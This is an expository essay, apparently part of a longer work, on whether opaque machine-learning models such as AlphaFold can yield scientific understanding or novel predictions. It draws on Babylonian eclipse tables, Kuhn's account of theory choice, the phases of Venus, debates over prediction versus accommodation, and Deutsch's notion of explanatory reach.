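# Can a black-box model give scientific understanding or predict phenomena no one has seen?

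## The question and the ideas it needs

A black-box model is a model fitted to data whose inner workings are too complex for its users to follow. Scientists use such models to predict the shapes of proteins, forecast the weather and find tumours in images of tissue, often with great accuracy. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether these models can add to our understanding of nature, and whether their successes are of the same kind as those of Copernicus or Einstein, whose theories had consequences that nobody had built into them.

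Long before computers, people made accurate forecasts without an account of why their methods worked. Between about 400 and 50 BCE, scribes in Babylonia computed tables for the Moon and the planets. Ossendrijver (2013), in *Working with tables*, counts about 360 of these tables and about 110 texts of instructions for computing them. To predict eclipses, the scribes relied on the Saros, a cycle of 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years, after which eclipses recur in much the same order. According to Brack-Bernsen and Steele, in *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy*, the Saros gave them the dates and times of possible eclipses. The cycle exceeds a whole number of days by about 6 to 9 hours, so a lunar eclipse seen at midnight may recur after sunrise, when the Moon is below the horizon. The scribes had rules for calculating this excess. In one, it rises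 and falls in a zigzag over 18 years, and in another, it varies with the month of the year.

The instruction texts set out the arithmetic without explaining why it should fit the sky. Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield's history *The Fabric of the Heavens*, as summarised in Science 2.0's *Why Greeks Were Theorists*, contrasts this approach with that of the Greeks. The Babylonians forecast very well, using careful records and mathematical skill, but could not explain why their forecasts came true, while the Greeks sought explanations and for a long time forecast rather badly. Hipparchus, a Greek astronomer whose work Ptolemy drew on, later based a theory of the Moon on numbers from Babylonian schemes, although those schemes had come without a theory.

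Today's best-known case is AlphaFold, a series of models from Google DeepMind. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines much of what the protein does in the cell. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence. According to Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, the first version won the field's regular contest in 2018, and AlphaFold 2, released in 2020, has predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Where biologists have compared these structures with data, a high fraction have been very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that, given this record, people are justified in believing the next structure AlphaFold 2 predicts. A biologist who believes it on those grounds may still have no idea why the protein has that shape.

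### How a model comes to fit its data

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a model until it reproduces answers people already have, rather than writing the rules that lead from a question to its answer. For example, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a neural network to recognise breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Each input is a small image of stained tissue, and each correct answer, or label, comes from pathologists who marked the tumours on the slides.

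A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on some function of the sum. Write θ for all the weights together and f_θ(x) for the output that the network returns for input x. Given n training pairs of an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ, training searches for weights that make the average error small:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

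Here ℓ measures how far an output lies from the label. The weights start at random values. For each weight, a program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average error. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure does not refer to cells or tumours. Pizzochero and Ratti describe training as selecting one function from the enormous family that the network's design makes possible.

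A network with millions of weights could reach a small error by storing its examples, so researchers test the finished model on labelled examples they kept out of training. Pizzochero and Ratti used ten slides from one Dutch hospital, training on up to 32,000 image patches from eight slides and testing on patches from the other two. Their score was the probability that the network ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score averaged 0.98 over five training runs.

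A score like that rules out memorising and estimates how well the network will do on more tissue from the same source. It does not show which features of the images the network relied on. Pizzochero and Ratti assume that some of these features come from the cancer and others from the way the hospital prepares its slides. A test on slides from the same hospital cannot separate the two, because every slide contains both.

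Reading the weights does not settle the matter either. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) points out that a typical model has millions of weights, that the largest have trillions, and that outside neuroscience the models contain no explicit representation of physical quantities. This is why people call them black boxes. The more exact word is "opaque". Buijsman and Durán use the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in it that bears on what it can justify. Opacity in this sense depends on the person and the time, and research can reduce it. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) identifies two sources of opacity in neural networks, which are that nobody can follow all the steps of the computation in a reasonable time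 and that nobody knows exactly which features of the data the network uses. Some products of machine learning are usually not opaque, such as a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a short series of questions.

The Babylonian tables were not opaque in Humphreys's sense, since a scribe could check every line of the arithmetic. But the scribes had no explanation for why the sky follows that arithmetic. Buijsman and Durán report two terms from Srećković and colleagues that fit this difference. A process explanation accounts for how a model arrived at an output, and a phenomenon explanation accounts for why something happens in the world. The scribes had only process explanations. AlphaFold's users lack full process explanations, and much of the dispute is about whether this also prevents them from having phenomenon explanations.

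### Three grades of the unseen

People often defend a model by pointing out that it was right about something absent from its training data. That can mean very different things, and naming three of them helps.

A *new case* is another case of a familiar kind, such as another patch from the same hospital or another protein that resembles known ones. Held-out testing measures success with new cases, and much of AlphaFold 2's success may be of this sort. Buijsman and Durán cite Skolnick and colleagues, who hold that the model works because the library of known structures is essentially complete for single protein domains, the units that make up larger proteins. If so, few natural domains differ greatly from everything in the training data.

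A *new range* is a region that the model's inputs and outputs can describe but that its training examples did not cover. Buijsman and Durán give the example of a network that replaces part of the physics in a climate model. It fails once the sea surface warms by more than 4 kelvin, which is beyond the temperatures in its training data. The border between a new case and a new range is not sharp. When Pizzochero and Ratti tested their network on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.94. A pathologist would see the same disease in these patches, even though a statistician would say the data come from a different source.

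A *new kind* is a phenomenon that the model's inputs and outputs do not describe. AlphaFold 2 takes a sequence and returns the positions of atoms. Its inputs and outputs do not describe the path by which the chain folds or the small molecules that some proteins need. Perrakis and Sixma, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, observe that AlphaFold can return an accurate fold for a single chain of haemoglobin, though in nature that fold would never exist on its own or without its haem group. Likewise, a table of planetary positions, however accurate, has no column for the bending of starlight by the Sun's gravity. Einstein's general relativity implied this effect, and Eddington's expedition then confirmed it.

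More data of the same sort cannot remove this limit, because a function can only return outputs from a fixed set. People can still use those outputs to notice something new. For example, if a planet strays from the positions in a table that has long been reliable, something may be pulling on it. The limit is much looser for a system that returns text or proofs, since a sentence can describe almost anything.

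### Knowing that, explaining why, and understanding

Baumberger (2011), in *Types of understanding*, uses global warming to distinguish knowing that something is so, knowing why it is so, and understanding why. Suppose a reliable climate scientist tells a friend that the Earth's mean temperature has risen since the middle of the twentieth century. The friend now knows that it has risen. If the scientist adds that the main cause is the growing concentration of greenhouse gases, the friend also knows why and can repeat the explanation. But Baumberger denies that the friend yet understands why. To understand, the friend would have to be able to show how temperature depends on the gases, infer the warming from their increase, and work out what a larger or smaller increase would have done. The friend would also need grounds for the explanation beyond an expert's word.

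Peter Lipton rejected the gap, holding that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Baumberger replies that a person could learn any number of further facts about how temperature depends on the gases and still be unable to apply them to a new situation. The disagreement matters for black-box models because someone who relies on a well-tested model is in much the same position as the scientist's friend.

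Baumberger also allows that understanding can involve some falsehood. Copernicus wrongly gave the Earth a circular orbit but still understood the motion of the planets better than Ptolemy had. Physicists explain how real gases behave using an ideal gas of point particles, which could not exist. Jonathan Kvanvig objects that calling it understanding when a central belief is false is only a courtesy, as when people call the whole of current science "knowledge". If Baumberger is right, a model need not represent the world exactly for people to understand something with it.

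All this concerns explanatory understanding, the grasp of why a phenomenon occurs. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how the items in a whole domain fit together, and Baumberger argues that people can have some of it without explanations. Baumberger's example is eighteenth-century biology as a pure science of classification. It revealed significant similarities among animals and let naturalists say correctly whether an animal of an unknown species would be warm-blooded, though it could not explain why. A black-box model that sorts its material well might help scientists in a similar way. But sorting alone would not be enough, because, as Baumberger notes, someone can know all the important facts in a domain without grasping how they are related. A list of two hundred million protein structures would not by itself provide that grasp.

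For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science largely avoided the topic of understanding. Carl Hempel warned that a worthless explanation can leave people feeling satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits Henk de Regt with the reply that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding itself. De Regt then needed a test that doesn't depend on the feeling. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), he and Dennis Dieks proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible. As worded in *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), the criterion is that a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

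Anyone who pictures a gas as a crowd of moving particles can see, without using an equation, that heating it in a sealed vessel will raise the pressure, because the particles move faster and strike the walls harder and more often. De Regt treats the ability to see such consequences as a test of whether a theory is intelligible. By his criterion, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and does not contradict itself.

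Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) applied the test to AI in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. They imagine an oracle that is right about every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction, and argue that scientists would still want to understand how its answers come about. They consider AlphaFold such an oracle for proteins, and think it does not directly provide new understanding but may help people reach it.

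This has some merit, since a biologist who wants to know what AlphaFold 2 returns for an altered sequence generally has to run it. But the verdict does not follow from the test alone. De Regt and colleagues offer the test as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, suited to quantitative theories, and expect other fields to need other tests, so a model that fails this one might pass another. A biologist can also use a structure from AlphaFold in an explanation that rests on ordinary chemistry, which is itself an intelligible theory. De Regt's criteria may also be too generous. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, which set them out, raises the worry that a just-so story, made up to suit the facts, could satisfy them.

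### Two meanings of "prediction"

Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti give as examples the label on a patch of tissue, next week's weather and the next word of a text, and they note that the term applies even when the input comes from the training data. Philosophers contrast prediction with accommodation. Following the philosopher Roger White, Pizzochero and Ratti say that a theory that entails a true datum accommodates it if the theory's makers built the theory to entail it, and predicts it if they did not. These definitions don't depend on when the datum became known, so a theory can predict a fact that people have known for centuries.

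From here on, an *output* is whatever a model returns, a *forecast* is an output about the future, and *prediction* has the meaning philosophers give it. A *novel prediction* is a prediction of something that was unknown, unexpected or unused when the theory was made. Accounts differ on which of these three is required.

There are three competing positions on black-box models. The first is that fitting a model to data yields neither understanding nor real prediction. Srećković and colleagues defend the claim about understanding, arguing that such models find only correlations. The second, which Beisbart and Räz attribute to Emily Sullivan, is that understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's opacity. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) puts forward the third, that science can rest on "naked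 prediction" alone, meaning accurate outputs with no theory behind them.

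## What Kuhn and the philosophers of novel prediction ask of a theory

All three positions assume some view of what a theory does beyond fitting its data. The most influential account comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science. He first developed it for astronomy in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), where he uses the term "conceptual scheme" for a picture of the world that ties many observations together. An early example is the ancient Greeks' two-sphere universe, in which a small, motionless Earth sits at the centre of a vast rotating sphere that carries the stars.

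Constantin Stoenescu explains in *Before Structure* that such a scheme is useful even to people who do not believe it. It replaces a huge number of separate observations with one picture, which is why navigators still use the two-sphere universe. An astronomer who believes the scheme also uses it to explain what happens in the sky and expects it to hold where nobody has looked, so it becomes "a powerful tool for predicting and exploring the unknown". Kuhn thought such belief was always hasty, since nobody can prove that a scheme is final, but it can be productive even when it is wrong. The two-sphere universe guided centuries of research on the planets, and Kuhn regarded Copernicus's moving Earth as a product of that research.

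In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared achievements, laws and model solutions that guide a field's research. Most of this research, which he called normal science, consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm. It does not aim at surprises, but Kuhn argued that it keeps producing them because a paradigm gives scientists precise instruments and expectations. He wrote that "anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm," since scientists must know exactly what should happen to recognize that something else has happened.

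In 1895, for example, Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed a coated screen glowing some distance from his shielded apparatus. He knew it should not glow, and seven weeks of experiments led him to X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow but discovered nothing. Expectations can also hide an anomaly. Kuhn describes an experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them impossible, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people almost always took the impossible cards for normal ones. With longer exposures they became uneasy, and most then saw what was wrong. But even at forty times the exposure needed to identify normal cards, more than a tenth of the impossible ones went unidentified.

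A new paradigm persuades scientists most easily when it solves the problems that put the old one in crisis. When it cannot do that, Kuhn thought, it can still make a strong case by predicting something that nobody suspected under the old one. His most dramatic example is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson, an opponent, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc. This seemed absurd, and even Fresnel had not anticipated it. When Fresnel demonstrated the spot, French resistance to his theory collapsed. Kuhn called such cases extremely rare, and thought they were persuasive because the result was shocking and nobody had built it into the theory.

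In his 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn named five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent with itself and with other accepted theories, broad in scope, and simple. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it should "disclose new phenomena or previously unnoted relationships among those already known". By this definition, a theory can be fruitful without predicting any new phenomenon, if it connects known facts that nobody had connected before.

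These texts imply three demands on a theory that is to tell us about more than the data it was made to fit. It should posit things and relations that matter beyond those data, make predictions definite enough to fail, and give researchers some idea of where to look next. Copernicus met the first demand by making the Earth a planet, which gave people a reason to think that other bodies in the sky might be like the Earth. A Babylonian eclipse table meets only the second. A scribe could check whether the Moon darkened on the predicted night, but the table posited nothing beyond the eclipses, so it gave the scribe no reason to investigate whether the Moon has mountains.

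### No rule settles the choice

Kuhn thought a theory could have these merits and still lose, or win without making better forecasts. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Kuhn points out that nobody would have made those improvements without other reasons to put the Sun at the centre.

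Other values favoured different systems. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because a stationary Earth was part of the physics that explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in explaining the rough features of the planets' motions, such as their occasional reversals of direction, for which he needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. But computing a planet's position took about as much work in either system. Copernicus also destroyed the old explanation of motion on Earth without supplying a new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* reports that philosophers call losing an explanation in this way "Kuhn-loss".

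In a postscript to *Structure*, Kuhn describes accuracy, simplicity and other criteria as values that scientists share but apply differently. Einstein found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected ordinary research to remove it. Kuhn thinks this variation is useful because research would stop if every scientist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be few or no revolutions if none did.

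Some philosophers have found this too loose. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects that the word "values" suggests that scientists choose their criteria freely, as people may choose what to care about. Samir Okasha's objection, as described in *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice*, uses a theorem about voting from the economist Kenneth Arrow. If each value ranks the competing theories, no procedure that meets certain reasonable conditions can combine the rankings into one. The paper defends Kuhn by drawing on the subjective element that he had always allowed.

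This looseness matters for black-box models in two ways. Kuhn calls accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five values, so his account does not justify dismissing an accurate method because it lacks the others. But he also holds that scientists choosing a paradigm must judge it less by its past achievements than by its promise for problems nobody has yet solved, and a record of accurate outputs does not by itself show such promise.

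### The phases of Venus

Two theories can agree on every recorded observation and still differ about something no one has recorded, as two accounts of Venus's motion show. In a simplified version of Copernicus's system, the Earth and Venus circle the Sun, and Venus's orbit is 0.72 times the size of the Earth's. In a simplified version of Ptolemy's, Venus moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around the Earth and always lies in the direction of the Sun.

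Take the distance from the Earth to the Sun as 1. Let u be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the Earth to the Sun, and let w be an arrow of length 1 pointing from the Sun to Venus as Copernicus places it. The position of Venus as seen from the Earth is then:

Copernicus: u + 0.72 w

Ptolemy: k · (u + 0.72 w)

The number k sets the size of Ptolemy's whole arrangement for Venus. Multiplying an arrow by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, and astronomers without telescopes could measure only direction. The two systems therefore put Venus at the same place in the sky on every date, whatever the value of k, so no one can work out k from a record of those positions, however long or exact.

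The phases of Venus depend on k. Venus shines by reflected sunlight, so half of it is always bright. The fraction of its disc that looks bright from Earth is (1 + cos φ)/2, where φ is the angle at Venus between the directions of the Sun and the Earth. For Copernicus, k is in effect 1, and Venus goes round the Sun. When Venus is on the far side of the Sun, φ is close to 0° and the planet looks small and almost full. When it is on the near side, φ approaches 180° and it becomes a large, thin crescent. Ptolemy's followers usually put the whole epicycle between the Earth and the Sun, which requires k to be below about 0.58. φ is then always more than 90°, so Venus never looks even half full. If they had put the epicycle entirely beyond the Sun, Venus would always have looked more than half full.

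In 1610 Galileo wrote to the astronomer Christopher Clavius about what he had seen of Venus through his telescope. The planet was small and round at first. It grew, became a half-disc near its greatest apparent distance from the Sun, and then narrowed to a crescent. Neither way of placing Ptolemy's epicycle allows this sequence. The half-disc also determines k. When Venus is at its greatest apparent distance from the Sun, the lines from it to the Earth and to the centre of its circle meet at a right angle. Venus looks half full when the lines from it to the Earth and to the Sun meet at a right angle. Both can be true at once only if the centre of the circle is the Sun.

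Copernicus had not built the phases of Venus into his system. As Schuster (2020) notes, the system fixes the relative distances of the planets, and geometry then determines what phase Venus should show. The theory therefore predicts the phases, whether or not Copernicus worked them out. For more than sixty years this prediction looked like a failure, because no one can see the phases with the naked eye. William Whewell, in *Sequel to Copernicus*, calls the missing phases a weak point in the theory and mentions one proposed explanation, that sunlight passes straight through the planet. The eighteenth-century astronomer John Keill told an unsubstantiated story in which Copernicus foretold that later astronomers would find the phases.

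A function fitted only to the recorded positions of Venus takes a date and returns a direction. It could get every direction right and still imply nothing about phases, because k makes no difference to any of the data. To get a phase out of it, someone would have to add distances and an assumption about where the planet's light comes from, and these additions would amount to a theory.

The phases of Venus did not prove that the Earth moves. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a system in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth, and Venus would show the same phases in it. Kuhn calls Brahe's system geometrically equivalent to Copernicus's. He also says that the telescope's discoveries won converts particularly among non-astronomers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Thomas S. Kuhn*, he regarded Galileo's observations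 more as propaganda for Copernicus than as proof.

### What makes a prediction novel

The phases of Venus were unknown, unexpected and unused when Copernicus made his theory, so they are a novel prediction on any account of novelty, but the accounts disagree about other cases. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate by Douglas and Magnus, reports that much of the discussion in the 1970s centred on the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos judged whole research programmes and held that a programme makes progress only if its theories lead to novel predictions and at least many of these turn out to be correct. The simplest reading of "novel" requires the fact to be unknown when the theory appears, which is easy to check by comparing the date of the theory with the date of the discovery.

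A test of novelty based on dates also has the awkward result that general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit doesn't count as novel. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and astronomers had known this for decades before general relativity accounted for it exactly. Yet Kuhn says that Einstein seems not to have anticipated this success and regarded it as a triumph. Elie Zahar and others therefore replaced the test. On the version that most philosophers now use, a fact is novel for a theory if the scientist did not use it to construct the theory. Applying this test requires finding out how the scientist worked, and historians still disagree about the Mercury case.

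Roger White's definitions are close to Zahar's test but depend on what scientists designed the theory to entail. If a scientist used a known fact as a clue without designing the theory to entail it, a strict reading of Zahar's test would disqualify the fact, but the theory could still count as predicting it under White's definitions.

A theory can accommodate one measurement and predict many others of the same sort. Fresnel's wave theory of light had one adjustable number, the wavelength. Once he had measured it, he could calculate the bright and dark fringes that light would make around an obstacle of any shape. Many of those fringes were novel in Zahar's sense, even if someone had already measured them.

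### Prediction against accommodation

Douglas and Magnus introduce the dispute with three imaginary scientists. The first derives a prediction from a theory and tests it successfully. The second collects evidence and then alters a theory to fit it. The third secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then predicts that the same evidence will turn up. Most people feel that the third has committed a serious fraud. But the fraud overstates the evidence for the theory only if prediction supports a theory better than accommodation, which means fitting a theory to evidence already collected.

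Whewell, Leibniz and Pierre Duhem thought that a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one already known. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed, and their case is strong. If two laboratories have the same theory and the same data, but one received the data a year earlier, the theory has the same implications in both and fits the data equally well. If support is a logical relation between a theory and the evidence, it cannot depend on when a laboratory received the data.

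The history of science does not settle whether predicting new phenomena should count for more than explaining known ones, because the famous cases usually involve both. Kuhn says French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed when the bright spot was demonstrated, but Douglas and Magnus find it unsurprising that the 1819 prize commission concentrated on Fresnel's precise fringe measurements. It is also unclear whether Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table won chemists over by predicting new elements or by putting the known ones in order.

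Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offer an explanation that partly supports each side. Because measurements contain error, ten scattered points may come from a straight line, yet a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all of them. Such a curve fits the errors as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting, and it will predict the next point badly. If a scientist's curve predicts new points well, it is probably not overfitted. A good fit to the points used to choose the curve is not evidence of this, which is also why machine-learning researchers hold examples back from training.

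Hitchcock and Sober add that a formula can sometimes do this job instead. The Akaike Information Criterion scores a curve by its fit and its complexity together. In its usual form it is

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

where p is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve and L is the probability that the best version of the curve gives to the data. A lower score is better, so each extra adjustable quantity has to raise ln L by more than 1 to be worth having. Once a curve has passed this test, they argue, novel prediction adds nothing further. They also use it to show that accommodation can be harmless. If Marsha measures her desk as 150 centimetres wide and concludes that it is between 149 and 151, she has fitted her hypothesis to the evidence, and nobody should mind.

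Douglas and Magnus accept the point about overfitting but doubt that the formula can replace prediction. The formula depends on assumptions that it can't be used to check. It also requires someone to sort curves into families before counting adjustable parameters, and a scientist could claim that a complicated polynomial has only one by fixing its other coefficients in advance. No such formula exists for theories, where a theorist can adjust explanations to fit the known facts in ways that nobody can count.

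They give two further reasons for valuing prediction. A prediction brings new evidence to a theory, or shows that a familiar fact is relevant to it, and rival theories then have to account for that evidence too. Repeated success also gives some reason to think that the explanations behind the predictions will be useful again. When chemists discovered argon, for example, it had no place in Mendeleev's table, so they added a column. The new column would have looked like an ad hoc fix if it had not quickly led to successful predictions of neon and other gases.

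Predictive success without an explanation is harder to interpret. Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula, gives the distances of most of the planets from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, as

0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. It gives 2.8 for a gap beyond Mars, where astronomers later found the asteroids, and 19.6 for Uranus, whose actual distance is 19.2. These were real successes with objects that nobody had seen when the formula appeared. Then came Neptune, for which the formula gives 38.8 and the true figure is about 30. Since the formula had no mechanism behind it, astronomers found it easy to dismiss the earlier successes as flukes. Douglas and Magnus think they would have been slower to do so if a theory had explained the pattern and had also predicted other things correctly.

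They conclude that prediction is a fallible sign of several merits, and that accommodated evidence still counts for something. This seems to be the best answer to Mill. Mill's side is right about someone who can see everything that went into a theory and judge whether its makers tuned it to the facts. Scientists are seldom in that position, and with a model of several million weights they almost never are, so how a theory came to fit the facts becomes evidence of how far to trust it.

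### Learning from examples

Kuhn thought that scientists rely on knowledge they gain from solving problems, as well as on laws they can write down. He noticed that physics students often read a chapter, believe they understand it, and then cannot solve the problems at the end. They know Newton's second law, f = ma, but it takes a different form for a falling stone, a pendulum and a pair of linked springs, and the text has no rule for finding the right one. Students overcome this difficulty when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kuhn called these model problems exemplars and came to regard them as the most important sense of "paradigm".

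In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn illustrates this with a boy, Johnny, walking through a zoo with his father. The father points out a swan. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father tells him it is a goose. After a few more corrections, Johnny can identify swans, geese and ducks as well as his father can, though he may be unable to say what a swan is.

Kuhn had begun an experiment to model this on a computer. The machine receives each stimulus as a string of n digits and applies a function to each digit, with a different function for each place in the string. The result is a point in a space of n dimensions. If gᵢ is the function for place i, the simplest measure of how far apart two stimuli s and t lie is

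d(s, t) = √( Σᵢ (gᵢ(sᵢ) − gᵢ(tᵢ))² )

In outline, supervised learning begins with someone telling the machine which stimuli belong together and which do not. The machine then learns its own functions, which place stimuli of the same kind close together and stimuli of different kinds far apart.

Kuhn argued that replacing the examples with rules would lose something. Suppose a philosopher draws a boundary around the points for all the swans that Johnny has seen. If the boundary is tight, the next swan may fall outside it. If it is wide enough to meet the boundary for geese, it no longer shows that no birds lie between the two. An intermediate boundary has to be redrawn as new birds appear, whereas Johnny can recognize them by similarity without adjusting anything. Kuhn insisted that knowledge drawn from examples is as systematic as knowledge of rules, and as open to analysis.

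Kuhn therefore gives us little reason to reject a model merely because nobody can state what it has learned. Johnny's knowledge even meets one of the demands on a theory, since he expects never to see a bird halfway between a swan and a goose, and he could be wrong. But Kuhn did not think that much scientific knowledge consists of learned similarity alone. Scientists combine it with general laws, and laws and geometry are what would let someone work out the phases of Venus before seeing them. Johnny also learned the categories of swans, geese and ducks from his father rather than discovering them himself.

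## The view that fitting data yields neither understanding nor real prediction

Sceptics about black-box models make two main arguments. The argument from reach is that an explanation applies to situations unlike any that people have observed, while training only checks a function against its data. The argument from opacity is that scientists cannot draw understanding from a model they do not understand. The two often appear together, but either could be right without the other. Bode's law is easy to understand but was badly wrong about Neptune's distance from the Sun, and a network might have found a true law of nature that nobody can read from its weights.

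### The argument from reach

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), uses "reach" for the power of some explanations to answer questions that nobody had in mind when devising them. His main example is the tilt of the Earth's axis. Astronomers first proposed the tilt to explain why the Sun's height in the sky changes over the year. Combined with a little knowledge of heat, the tilt also explains the seasons, because sunlight falls more directly on the hemisphere that leans towards the Sun and warms it more. From this explanation alone, an ancient Greek who had never travelled more than a few hundred kilometres could have worked out that the southern hemisphere has winter during the northern summer and that the summer Sun shines at midnight near the poles.

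Suppose this Greek finds the conclusion about the south absurd and changes the theory so that the seasons come everywhere at the times the tilt theory predicts for the known world. The new version fits every observation the Greek has and is just as testable. But it no longer explains the seasons, even in the known world, because a tilted axis cannot cause the same season all over the planet. Deutsch calls a good explanation "hard to vary" for this reason. The myth that winter comes when the goddess Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, since another god or another grievance would do as well.

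A flexible function fitted to Mediterranean temperatures is also easy to vary. Two versions can fit the Mediterranean records equally well while one predicts a warm January in Australia and the other a cold one.

Deutsch does not claim that every rule without an explanation fails beyond familiar cases. Someone who has watched many conjuring shows can correctly predict that the person sawn in half will reappear unharmed. They may also know that balls placed under cups will vanish, but not whether the trick would work with lighted candles. The rule may well hold for candles, but only someone who knows how the trick works can tell in advance. The argument therefore has a strong version, that black-box models fail far from their data, and a weaker one, that nobody can know beforehand where they will fail. Success in an unfamiliar case counts against only the strong version.

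The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), makes a similar point about the standard mathematical theory of learning, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984. A learner sees m examples drawn at random from some distribution and looks for a rule that fits them all, among |H| candidates that include the true one. Call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets all m examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| · (1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

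m = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

examples. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidate rules, and with ε and δ both set at 1%, about 7,400 examples are enough. This is a remarkable result, since it describes conditions under which learning from experience is almost certain to work.

But the guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples, which Aaronson considers the theory's most serious drawback. The theory describes a student who crams for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not how Einstein, or Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, could forecast things "different in kind from anything yet observed". Aaronson cites Deutsch on the reach of explanations and calls a mathematical theory of explanatory learning an outstanding open problem.

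Models may still predict well without a guarantee that they will. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network might learn the difference between cats and dogs, or it might learn a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit the photographs, and a network can represent them about equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, yet the standard theorems cannot explain why. The explanation must lie in the learner's inductive bias, meaning which rules it favours. Aaronson, Lee and Li prove that a bias towards rules that use few features can be enough for a learner to generalise correctly, provided those features vary in the new cases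 much as they did in training.

The argument from reach can now be set out in steps.

1. A model makes real predictions about unfamiliar situations only if something besides its fit to past cases makes it right about them.
2. Many functions fit the past cases equally well and disagree about unfamiliar situations.
3. *Open to test:* nothing in the design or training of a black-box model favours the functions that are right about unfamiliar situations.

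Therefore, black-box models do not make real predictions about unfamiliar situations, and when they are right about one, it is luck.

Researchers can test the claim about design and training by moving a model into a range that its examples did not cover. They need no experiment to know that a model whose outputs are temperatures will never predict a new kind of particle. *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a much broader claim by the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams, who could "see no mechanism" by which machines might produce a Kuhnian revolution and so establish a new physical law. That claim is about machines in general, so it does not follow from an argument about fitted functions.

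### The argument from opacity

*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) applies Deutsch's ideas to machine learning. It adds that a trained model gives scientists "yet another phenomenon that needs an explanation" instead of explaining the original one.

The philosopher Florian Boge has developed this objection in the most detail. In the equation for a mass bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for the mass's position and another for friction, so a physicist can ask what more friction would do. A neural network's weights stand for nothing when training begins, and scientists seldom know whether they stand for anything afterwards. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that such a model at first represents only a wholesale connection between inputs and outputs.

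Boge divides the opacity of these models into two dimensions. One is how the model works, including how training changes it. The other is what the model has picked up from the data to become successful. He considers them independent because researchers can investigate either one alone. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, for example, measured how much information each layer of a network carried about its inputs and labels as training went on. They used patterns of dots on a sphere, and their analysis did not depend on what the dots represented.

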